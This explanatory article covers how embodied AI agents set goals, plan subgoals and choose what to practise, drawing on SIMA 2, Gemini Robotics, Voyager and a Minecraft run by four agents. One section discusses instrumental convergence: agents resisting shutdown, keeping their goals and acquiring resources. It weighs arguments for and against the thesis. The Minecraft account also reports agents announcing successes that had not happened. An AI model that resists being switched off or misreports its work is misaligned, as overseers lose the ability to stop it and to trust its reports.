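# Autonomous goal setting and open-ended self-improvement in embodied AI agents

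## What does it mean for an embodied agent to set its own goals?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, which may be a robot or a character in a simulated world. Most embodied agents do what people tell them. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have tried to build agents that find their own things to do and get better at them without a teacher, and large pretrained AI models have recently made such agents much easier to build. But developers may still use the phrase "sets its own goals" for different abilities, such as planning the steps of an order from a person or practising exercises written by a second AI model.

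### How an embodied agent works

Suppose an AI agent controls a character in a survival game, and a player types "build a campfire". According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent has goals, perceives its environment, makes decisions, acts on them and learns from experience. Here the goal is the campfire, perception is a stream of screen images, and the actions are key presses and mouse movements. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent with this setup, which receives only the pixels a human player would see and none of the game's internal data. In one demonstration, the agent built a campfire from a diagram, with a larger model giving it instructions.

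The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent perceives to what it does. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on exploration by language-model agents, writes it as

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g)

which means that the policy π picks the action a at step t in the light of the history H (everything the agent has seen and done so far) and the goal g. Change g to "find water" and the same screen should lead to different key presses. A *reward* function R(τ, g) then maps the whole attempt τ to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

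Developers have two main ways of getting a good policy. In training by demonstration, also called imitation learning, people play the game while software records their screens and key presses, and the network learns to reproduce the key presses from the screens. In reinforcement learning, the agent itself plays, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Training normally maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a single reward of 1 for lighting a campfire, a fire after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start and a fire after 300 steps about 0.05, so training favours the quicker route. But an agent that presses keys at random will almost never build a campfire, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and gives it nothing to learn from. Developers often train on demonstrations first to get past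 this problem, as the SIMA Team did.

Many current embodied agents begin as foundation models, large networks pretrained on text, images and video from the internet. A *vision-language-action model* is a foundation model that takes in images and text and produces actions. Pretraining gives a model a good idea of what a campfire is and what goes into one, but very little of the motor skill. When the SIMA Team ran two of Google's Gemini models on its game tasks without training them on actions, the smaller succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger 7.0%.

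### Who supplies the goal and who judges success

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) defines a goal as a compact representation of the thing to achieve, together with a function that measures progress towards it. For the campfire, the representation might be an encoding of the player's sentence, and the function might check for a burning fire on the screen. In most reinforcement learning, an engineer provides both parts. An agent can take over one without the other, so it helps to ask about them separately.

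| What the agent does | With the campfire | Who supplies the goal | Who judges success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries out an instruction | A player types "build a campfire" | A person | A person, or a check that a person wrote |
| Chooses subgoals for a given goal | The agent decides to collect wood, then stone | A person supplies the final goal, the agent supplies the steps | Usually the agent for each step, and a person or their check for the whole |
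| Invents tasks to practise | With no player present, the system proposes "build a campfire" as an exercise | A task setter, the component that proposes what to practise | A judge, the component that scores the attempt |
| Acts with no task | Nobody asks for anything, and the agent may or may not make a fire | Nobody, unless the agent forms a goal of its own | Often nobody |

A task's length and difficulty don't affect where it falls in the table. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a run in which agents coordinated with one another, recovered from failures and pursued their goal for more than a day. The agents had a great deal of independence in choosing steps, but the researchers had set the goal. A step like "collect wood" also isn't a goal in its own right, because without the campfire the agent would have no reason to collect wood.

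*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between executing instructions, discovering subgoals and formulating goals, and finds that current methods mostly discover subgoals. It also describes agents as unable to maintain and pursue goals by themselves over long interactions. The Minecraft result, which came out two months later, makes that description largely outdated but doesn't change the finding about formulating goals.

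A system proposes a practice task, such as building a campfire, because it might learn something from trying, not because anyone needs the result. An early embodied example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023 built around a language model. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, describe how Voyager keeps track of what it can already do, weighs candidate tasks by how much they would explore and how learnable they look, and picks the next one. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by an expert. Its designers fixed how it learns each task, and Voyager does not change that method.

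An agent given no task usually still has instructions, so it is less autonomous than it may appear. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, studied a small language-model agent that works with files and code and has no body. When the user gave it no task, its instructions were to propose one. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for identifying perfect and square numbers, which are all standard exercises in the text such models train on. It explored its own directory only when the prompt encouraged it to. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which operate in a simulated world, also start with a system prompt and a set of memory files.

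Whether an agent sets its own goals depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundary. The policy receives "build a campfire" as the same input g whether a player typed it or a task setter generated it. If the agent is only the policy, the goal comes from outside in both cases. If the agent also includes the task setter and the judge, it sets its own goal in the second case. Colas and colleagues' survey illustrates this with Agent57, a reinforcement-learning system that chooses, at the start of each episode, how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploring. Its designers never mentioned goals and treated the mechanism that makes this choice as external to the agent. If we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes *autotelic* without any change to its code. The survey uses this word, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their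 own goals.

The wider boundary, which treats the whole system as the agent, is more useful for asking what a person did or did not decide. A self-set goal is then one that this system produces without a person specifying it. People still shape the goal indirectly, and Liu and van der Schaar address the objection that planning isn't truly the agent's if a human programmed it to plan its own learning. They argue on functional grounds that, since humans start every agent off, what matters is who makes the decisions during learning.

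That test seems workable, though we can learn little from it about how wide the agent's choice is. Nachkov and colleagues point out that architecture, objectives and environment constrain every system, and that even a vague prompt, such as one asking for long-term creative impact, narrows what the agent will choose. An agent also needs little freedom of choice to count as autotelic. Colas and colleagues separate four things an agent could learn to do: represent goals, work out which goals are possible, select among them, and measure its own success. They call any agent that selects among goals autotelic, so the label applies even to a program that chooses from ten goals an engineer wrote and scores itself with ten checks the same engineer wrote.

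### What changes when an agent improves itself

Setting goals is separate from improving, since an agent can get better at a fixed list of tasks that people chose, or invent its own tasks and learn nothing from them. "Self-improvement" covers at least three kinds of change. Suppose the agent keeps failing to build its campfire because it opens the build menu before it has enough stone.

One remedy is to update the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network. The system collects the agent's own attempts, keeps those that pass a check, and retrains the network on them, after which the agent tends to gather stone first. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that this loop already works for tasks with verifiable answers. For robots, it requires a check that reliably distinguishes success from failure and retraining that preserves the model's general abilities.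 PEAR, one of the survey's examples, trains a reasoning model of 27 billion parameters entirely in simulation, with rewards for task success and no demonstrations. This is presumably possible because a pretrained reasoning model starts out performing far better than an agent that presses keys at random.

The agent can instead leave its weights alone and write to memory. A note such as "collect the stone before opening the build menu" is enough if the agent reads it next time. Voyager stores each new skill as a short program and runs the program when it needs the skill again. A person can open a memory file and delete a bad line, which nobody can do with weights. But memory is only as useful as what the agent chooses to record. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues sometimes saved the result of a task without saving the task itself, and on its next run it set itself the same task again. It generated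 the most varied tasks when it was told to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

A third option is to rewrite the software around the model, called the scaffold or harness. It consists of the prompts, the tools and the loop that controls when the model is called. Here the fix might be a new step that counts the stones before every attempt to build. This option overlaps with memory, since Voyager's stored programs are both memory and code that it runs. Surveys therefore classify the methods differently. Liu and van der Schaar group memory, tools and source code as "training-free" learning, while *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists model, context, tools and architecture. An embodied agent's body can also be changed, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* includes body redesign alongside changes to the model and the harness.

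### Two kinds of "play"

Announcements often describe this sort of learning as play, but the word covers different kinds of learning. In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent becomes more challenging as the learner improves, and the rules of the game determine who won. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses a closely related method in laser-tag and car-racing games. The training system keeps a population of co-players and chooses the pairings of opponent and level on which the learner falls furthest short of what it could have achieved.

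*Self-directed practice* needs no opponent, because the agent learns from tasks and scores that the system generates for itself. Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) calls this "self-directed play", in which a Gemini model provides the tasks and estimates the reward. Those estimates can be wrong. The rules of laser tag determine who wins, but a model watching a video of a half-built campfire can misjudge whether it counts as a campfire, and the agent will then learn from the mistake.

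In everyday use, "play" also means activity for its own sake, and psychologists use the word this way when they describe infants. An agent can engage in self-play or self-directed practice without playing in this sense.

### From curiosity to foundation models

The idea of rewarding a machine for exploring is older than deep learning. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what happens after an action. An earlier scheme of Schmidhuber's had rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. The controller would then seek out surprises, and move on once the model had learned to predict them and the reward stopped.

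Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails wherever something stays unpredictable. Such an agent might watch a campfire forever, because it can never fully predict the next flicker. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the predictions. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules, this system reduced the model's error on the predictable part up to ten times faster than random exploration did.

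Developmental robotics, a field that draws on how children learn, brought the idea to robots. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argued that a robot that learns throughout its life should be able to do thousands of things, too many for engineers to write a reward function for each by hand. Engineers are also bad at guessing which version of a task a robot will find easy. The researchers therefore put a robot on a baby's play mat among objects it could learn to handle, and rewarded it for learning progress, measured as a fall in its prediction errors. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, shifted to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. They also noted that a robot rewarded for prediction errors themselves might run into a wall repeatedly, because it can never predict the bounce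 exactly.

A curious machine in this tradition does not need a goal. Colas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intrinsic motivation, one based on rewards about prediction and the other on rewards for achieving self-generated goals. Schmidhuber's controller uses the first kind. It never represents a campfire as something to bring about, and if it builds one, it does so because building fires happened to improve its predictions. Autotelic agents use the second kind, so their designers must work out how a machine can generate goals worth having, a problem that curiosity researchers could mostly avoid.

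*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed pursuing general AI through an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much as possible of the whole system by itself. Clune contrasted this with the "manual" path that, on Clune's account, most researchers were following, in which they discover the building blocks one at a time and hope that somebody manages to assemble them. An AI-generating algorithm would have to learn network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments to learn in. Clune thought the last of these was the hardest and least studied. The two main arguments for the approach are that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision, and that Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence once from a very simple algorithm. Clune concedes that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and that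 nobody knows how to abstract from it an algorithm that needs only a feasible amount.

Clune also hoped that this research would inform work on open-ended algorithms, which innovate endlessly. More precisely, a process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The flickering flames don't qualify because, although they are always new, the observer learns nothing from them. An agent that builds the same campfire every day doesn't qualify either, because its campfires soon stop being new.

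Later work followed Clune's plan only in part. Embodied agents trained from scratch with deep learning had mostly failed outside their training settings, so developers turned to pretrained models, which also proved to be a convenient source of goals. Nachkov and colleagues observe that earlier curiosity methods attach rewards to individual actions, whereas a language model can state an entire goal in a sentence. The SIMA Team cite Clune both for automatic task creation and for the prospect of endless generated worlds, but their agent starts from a pretrained Gemini model and a large amount of human gameplay rather than bootstrapping intelligence from nothing.

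A drawback of using a language model to write an agent's goals is that the goals reflect the model's own tendencies. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested several language models in a controlled setting where the learner picks its own goals. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, and none covered the range that people did.

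## How does an agent break a given goal into subgoals?

A player's instruction to "build a campfire" leaves out nearly everything the agent has to do. The agent must find wood and stone, open the build menu, choose a spot, and turn each of those steps into key presses. SIMA 1, the SIMA Team's earlier agent, produced key presses directly from the instruction and the current image, and it could follow only short, direct instructions. Newer agents write out intermediate steps as text, either with a single model that writes the steps for itself as it goes along or with a slower model that writes them for a faster one to carry out.

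### One model that reasons between actions

SIMA 2 can work as a single model. It receives the latest screen image and a history that includes the user's instructions and the model's earlier text. It outputs text in a fixed format. Ordinary software turns some of this text into key presses and mouse movements and shows some to the user as dialogue. The rest is internal reasoning, which goes back into the history, so the model's next actions depend on it.

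In one demonstration, a user told the agent to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. The agent wrote that its target was the red house down the street on the right, then walked there. It had reworded "coloured like a ripe tomato" as "that red house" before it had to choose key presses, and the new wording is much closer to the instructions in its training data.

The model has to learn to write such text, but recordings of people playing games don't include the players' thoughts. The SIMA Team took a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue that fitted the images and the player's actions. This teaches the agent to give plausible reasons for what it does, but they may not be its real reasons.

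Robots can use the same method. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that can "think" in words before it moves. Given the task of sorting clothes, it might write that the gripper should move left, closer to the clothes, and then produce the motor commands to do so. Robots got noticeably further through multi-step tasks with this setting on. The paper attributes the improvement to replacing one hard translation, from a vague instruction to motor commands, with two easier ones. Pretraining on text and images has already prepared the model to turn the instruction into a worded step, and turning that step into motor commands is fairly simple.

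The written steps also help when something goes wrong. While a humanoid robot was packing a bag, a water bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near its left hand. The model's next written step was to pick up the bottle with that hand.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A single model has to be quick enough to control a body, which limits its size. The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite for this reason, although Gemini Pro generally reasons better. They then tried using both. In the combined system, Gemini Pro is the planner and SIMA 2 is the controller:

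(gᵢ, mᵢ) = Planner(recent video, mᵢ₋₁, g)

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, gᵢ) for the next k steps

Here g is the player's goal. Every k steps, Gemini Pro receives the recent video and mᵢ₋₁, the text summary it wrote on its previous call. It writes an instruction gᵢ for SIMA 2, such as "collect some wood", and a new summary mᵢ for its next call. The summary serves as Gemini Pro's long-term memory, since the video covers only recent events. If the summary omitted that the agent had already collected the stone, Gemini Pro could easily send the agent for stone again.

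The SIMA Team's agent built a campfire from a diagram. It read the steps from the picture, tracked which ones it had finished, and announced when it had the materials and needed to open the build menu. The team presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate for it.

Because its planner runs on a timer, SIMA 2 may finish a subgoal, or fail hopelessly at it, well before the next call to the planner. The robot system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* instead changes subgoals when its planner judges that a step is complete. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is an "embodied reasoning" model trained to understand space, plan tasks and estimate progress. The controller is the vision-language-action model that thinks before it moves, and the planner calls it as a tool, as it might call a web search.

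A robot can break a goal into several layers of subgoals. Suppose a user asks it to pack a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, selects which clothes to take, and sends the controller an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The controller splits that instruction into movements of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may split those into smaller steps, such as closing the gripper.

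The team compared three versions of this system on eight long tasks with two kinds of robot. The controller by itself, with thinking on, reached progress scores of up to 44%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner, the scores were often near 80%. (A progress score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it isn't a success rate.) In a third version, the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the special training. The team sorted the failures of the two versions that had planners:

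| What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from better planning. The controller, which was the same in both versions, also failed less often, presumably because it received more sensible instructions.

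Google DeepMind has since replaced both halves. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner it released in July 2026, works out the next step while the robot is still moving. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner follows continuous video and can retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that it can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and that it can coordinate several robots.

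Its estimates of progress are still rough. When Hansen and Xu's team asked it to place video frames in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete, it chose correctly 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

Parada announced the newest controller, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, with a success rate of 96% (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). It notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts this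 covers or how long the task takes.

### The arithmetic of long plans

A success rate that is good for a single task can be too low for each step of a long plan. If a plan has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole plan fail, then the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. For example, a plan with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success.

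Retrying changes this a great deal. Let d be the share of failures that the agent notices, and suppose that it retries each of those once. A step can now succeed at the first attempt, or fail, be noticed and succeed at the second, so its probability of success is

q = p + (1 − p) · d · p

and the plan's is qⁿ. For twenty steps at 95%:

| Share of failures noticed | Success per step | Success of the whole plan |
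| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four fifths | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

If a controller fails once in 20 attempts, an agent that notices every failure and retries once can cut the failure rate to one in 400. Engineers would probably find it very hard to improve the controller itself that much. An agent that misses half its failures loses much of this benefit, which is one reason progress tracking gets so much attention in the ER models.

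The formula assumes that the second attempt is no harder than the first, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again with the same glass. It also assumes that failures are independent. If a step fails because the agent has misunderstood the situation, the retry will probably fail for the same reason, and the agent needs a new plan.

One retry per step also isn't enough for very long plans. A plan of a thousand steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed only about 8% of the time even if the agent noticed every failure and retried once. An agent that can retry without limit will eventually finish, as long as each step has some chance of success and no failure is final. Failures still delay it, because a step with probability p of success takes 1/p attempts on average.

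### Four agents and a dragon

Agents in Minecraft have recently carried out a plan with thousands of steps. To finish the game, a player has to gather materials in two dimensions, find an underground stronghold, open a portal to a third dimension and defeat the Ender Dragon. When the reinforcement-learning system Dreamer taught itself to find diamonds in about nine days of continuous play, Clune called defeating the dragon an even bigger target for AI in Scientific American.

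In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated world. In one paragraph, they told the agents to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode and to decide among themselves how to share the work. The researchers assigned no roles and supplied no strategy. They did give the agents general instructions, applicable to any environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write lessons in a shared memory and report honestly.

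Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one to walk to a place and mine all the iron nearby, and ran it through Mineflayer, an open-source library with functions for walking, digging, crafting and finding routes. The agent then read the text that came back, rather than looking at a screen, and wrote another program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The language model therefore did the planning and also wrote a new controller for each step.

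The team defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, sent each other 229 chat messages and died 605 times.

| Time into the run | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of work in the chat |
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether, the second dimension |
| About 5 h 30 min | Fifteen ender pearls are in a shared chest |
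| 10 h 46 min | The team has worked out where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End, the dragon's dimension, is open |
| About 21 h | One agent works out why the dragon keeps recovering |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

An agent called janesick proposed the first plan, and another, auratian, replied within a minute with a different one. The agents still soon settled into roles. gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal. The roles changed as the goal required. Later, janesick found the fortress where the team could get blaze powder. It also estimated the stronghold's location, with an error of 43 metres, by throwing two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the stronghold, from different places and calculating where their paths crossed.

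They also rescued each other's work. When auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes needed for the portal, two agents sent bulicame the exact location and the time the items would vanish, and bulicame reached the items with two and a half minutes to spare. What one agent learned could also help the others. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four agents later wrote programs containing a helper function with the fix, 655 in total.

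Getting blaze powder back from the Nether took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. The slowest part was the End, where the agents spent nearly 14 hours, about half the run, and the dragon killed them 69 times. Repeating the same attack could not work because ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed this out and found that an agent could reach each crystal by stacking dirt and climbing it. The team took another four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

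This fits the error rate well. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, so a plan of this length would fail if failures were final, but a dead player in Minecraft can respawn and try again. Noticing failures also mattered. One of auratian's programs announced a success that had not happened, and auratian corrected the message two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia spotted the contradiction within three minutes. Retrying didn't help against the crystals, because the agents had the wrong plan.

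The researchers state several limits. They report a single run, so the setup's success rate is unknown. They used Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact blocks and creatures nearby, even behind solid rock, as well as the dragon's internal state. The researchers consider playing from pixels, as SIMA 2 does, much harder. The game server also restarted six times. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so the run is evidence that a model can turn knowledge into a day of coordinated work, but it gives little evidence of how the model would cope with an unfamiliar game.

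The researchers call this, to their knowledge, the first autonomous completion of the game from start to finish with no Minecraft-specific tools beyond the standard Mineflayer library. The qualification matters because two community projects they cite had recently reported killing the dragon. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and played on Normal difficulty. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for fast completion.

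### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Much of what the four agents did in the first two hours would have made sense whatever goal the researchers had set. Food, beds and iron tools help a player build a castle as well as kill a dragon. But Eyes of Ender have few uses besides finding a stronghold and opening its portal.

A subgoal is *instrumental* if the agent pursues it for the sake of something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

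The argument starts from the observation that an agent can do more towards almost any goal if it keeps running and has more resources. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions well will discover this. If it also chooses actions for their effect on its goal, it will try to keep running and gather resources without being told to. It may also resist people who want to switch it off.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or keep running, and that if it keeps running it can build a campfire, a shelter or a boat. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, there is a three in four chance that the goal favours staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves general results of this kind for agents that act optimally in environments with certain symmetries.

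The conclusion depends on the example's assumptions. The agent must care about future outcomes, understand that being switched off would prevent them, and have a goal that doesn't already give weight to letting people stop it. Most importantly, we can learn about real agents by counting goals only if their goals are spread over the possibilities roughly as we counted them. Developers train agents on particular tasks, often with instructions to stop when asked, rather than picking goals at random.

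J. Dmitri Gallow raises a related objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), arguing that the thesis is weaker than Bostrom supposed even if we pick goals at random. Using decision theory, Gallow found that rational agents with random desires would tend towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later, but found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

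This seems a good reply to the claim that nearly any capable agent will seek power, but it is weaker against particular cases. An agent with a long task might have a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and we can see this without a theory of random goals. Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on how its developers trained it and what other goals it has learned.

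The Minecraft run illustrates the mild part of the thesis. Agents with one distant goal spent hours on food, tools and shelter, though nobody had listed those as steps. They also treated staying alive as a means to the goal, and gave it up when dying was more useful. A player who dies in Minecraft returns to its bed, so the agents deliberately jumped into the void to leave the End. All four once did this within six minutes, because emptying the dimension would reset a dragon that had got stuck.

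We can't learn much from the run about the more worrying part. Convergence is a claim about many different goals, and these agents had only one. They may have collected food and iron because guides to Minecraft recommend it, and the model had read a lot about Minecraft. Dying in the game also didn't stop an agent, since the model kept running on its own machine. The researchers could have paused or ended the run but never needed to, so no agent had to choose between finishing the task and letting people stop it. It would be better to test the same agents on many unrelated goals in a game they didn't know, and to tell them partway through that the run was about to end.

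## How does an agent choose what to practise next?

The researchers told the four agents in the Minecraft run to kill a dragon, so the agents didn't have to choose a goal. An agent that practises by itself has to choose from everything it could attempt, such as collecting wood, building a campfire or laying sticks in slightly different rows. It would learn nothing from most attempts, because it can already do the task or has no chance of doing it yet.

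*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes such an agent with four parts. The goal space G is the set of goals the agent could pursue. The policy π(· | H, g) and the success function R(τ, g) work as they did for the campfire. The new part is a sampling rule D, which gives each goal in G a probability of coming next. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a goal g from D.
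2. Attempt it with π(· | H, g).
3. Score the attempt with R(τ, g), as 1 or 0.
4. Update the policy with the result, and update D with the agent's record so far.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, state what a good sampling rule should achieve. Write P(g) for the probability that the agent succeeds at goal g. The rule should make

J = the average of P(g) over all goals in G

as high as possible after a fixed number of attempts. An agent that practised only wood-collecting would succeed at nearly everything it tried, and J would hardly move.

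### Learning progress and learnability

*Learning progress* on a goal is the amount by which practice raises the agent's chance of success:

LP(g) = P(g) after k more attempts − P(g) now

An agent can't know in advance how much practising a goal will improve its performance, so most methods assume that recent progress will continue. They measure that progress as P(g) now minus P(g) k attempts ago, where P(g) is the agent's performance on goal g.

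*Learnability* depends only on the agent's current success rate p, and equals p(1 − p). According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the score favours levels that the agent solves intermittently but has not mastered. If the agent attempts a task twice, the probability of one success and one failure is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the score. Reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

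Suppose an agent has three tasks, and we measure its success rate before and after a period of practice:

| Task | Success rate | Learning progress | Learnability now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect wood | 95% → 96% | 0.01 | 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.04 |
| Build a campfire | 30% → 45% | 0.15 | 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25 |
| Build a boat | 0% → 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under both rules, the agent picks the campfire. If it instead samples tasks in proportion to their scores, it practises the campfire 94% of the time under learning progress and 87% under learnability, and practises wood the rest of the time.

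A fourth task might be guessing the result of a coin toss. The agent will always succeed half the time, so its learning progress is zero. But the task's learnability is 0.25, the highest possible score and just above the campfire's 0.2475, so an agent that always chose the task with the highest learnability would guess coin tosses forever.

Learning progress is much harder to estimate than learnability because it requires two accurate measurements. If we estimate the success rate on the campfire task from 20 attempts before practice and 20 after, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, as large as the improvement we are trying to detect.

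Neither rule distinguishes an impossible task from one the agent is about to learn, because the boat scores zero in both cases. Agents therefore need to try some tasks at random. Gaven and colleagues' agent starts by choosing all its goals at random and later reduces the random share to 20%. Both their system and OMNI, described below, use the absolute value of learning progress, so if the agent's success at collecting wood fell from 96% to 70%, the drop would count as a reason to practise collecting wood again.

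### Why novelty isn't enough

A simpler rule is to reward the agent for anything new. *Novelty search* stores a description of each past behaviour and rewards a new behaviour more the further it is from the stored ones. This works reasonably well in a maze, since an agent that has visited one corridor has to find another to keep earning reward.

Rewarding an agent for novelty fails when the world contains a source of noise. For example, a maze might contain a television showing static on a screen of 64 by 64 black or white dots. The screen can show 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different pictures, so the agent will never see the same one twice. If the agent's stored descriptions include what it sees, every picture counts as a discovery, and the agent can collect its reward by standing still. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, call this the "noisy TV" problem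 and describe it as mistaking noise for novelty. Schmidhuber encountered the same problem with a reward for prediction errors.

Here too, rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from wasting time on tasks it cannot improve at. Choosing tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), solves only part of this problem. The agent will ignore a task it can never do, but it can still waste time on one whose outcome depends on luck, as with the coin.

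### Estimating progress on millions of goals

An agent can stop now and then to test itself on each of three tasks, but not on each of millions. Earlier systems therefore grouped goals and tracked progress for each group, though a person usually had to define the groups.

Gaven and colleagues trained the agent's own language model to predict how likely the agent is to succeed at a goal described in words. A correct prediction for "grow a lion" should carry over to similar animals, so the agent can estimate its progress on some goals without trying them. The system keeps older copies of the predictor and estimates learning progress on a goal by comparing the current prediction with an older copy's.

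They tested this in Little-Zoo, a small world described entirely in text, where the agent picks up objects and combines them. Growing an animal takes several steps, and an agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants. Little-Zoo has about 20 million combinations of instruction and scene. They trained the agent on a sample of 25,000, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved carnivores.

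After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. No other method did this without human-defined groups. On goals it had never seen, its predictions of its own success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. An agent with human-defined groups still learned faster, mainly because all the impossible goals had been put into one group that it could quickly discard. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and the researchers advise against extending the findings to real-world settings.

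### Language models as task setters

All these rules choose among goals that somebody has already listed. A language model can write new ones, as one does for Voyager. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 propose one task at a time. Its instructions gave the overall aim as "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and told it not to propose anything too hard. GPT-4 also received

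- the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, and the time of day
- the blocks and creatures nearby, and the type of terrain
- the tasks the agent had completed and those it had failed
- some questions and answers about the situation, which a cheaper model wrote.

In Voyager, an agent in a desert might get a task about sand or cactus before one about iron. GPT-4 guesses what the agent could manage next from the lists of completed and failed tasks. Voyager doesn't calculate learning progress, and its only criterion for whether a task is interesting is the instruction to seek variety.

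Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%. But a random curriculum is a weak baseline in Minecraft, where nearly every tool requires an earlier one. An agent told to make a diamond pickaxe before it has any wood will fail whatever its abilities. The result therefore shows that the order of tasks matters, but not that a language model chooses tasks better than a rule based on a measure such as learning progress would.

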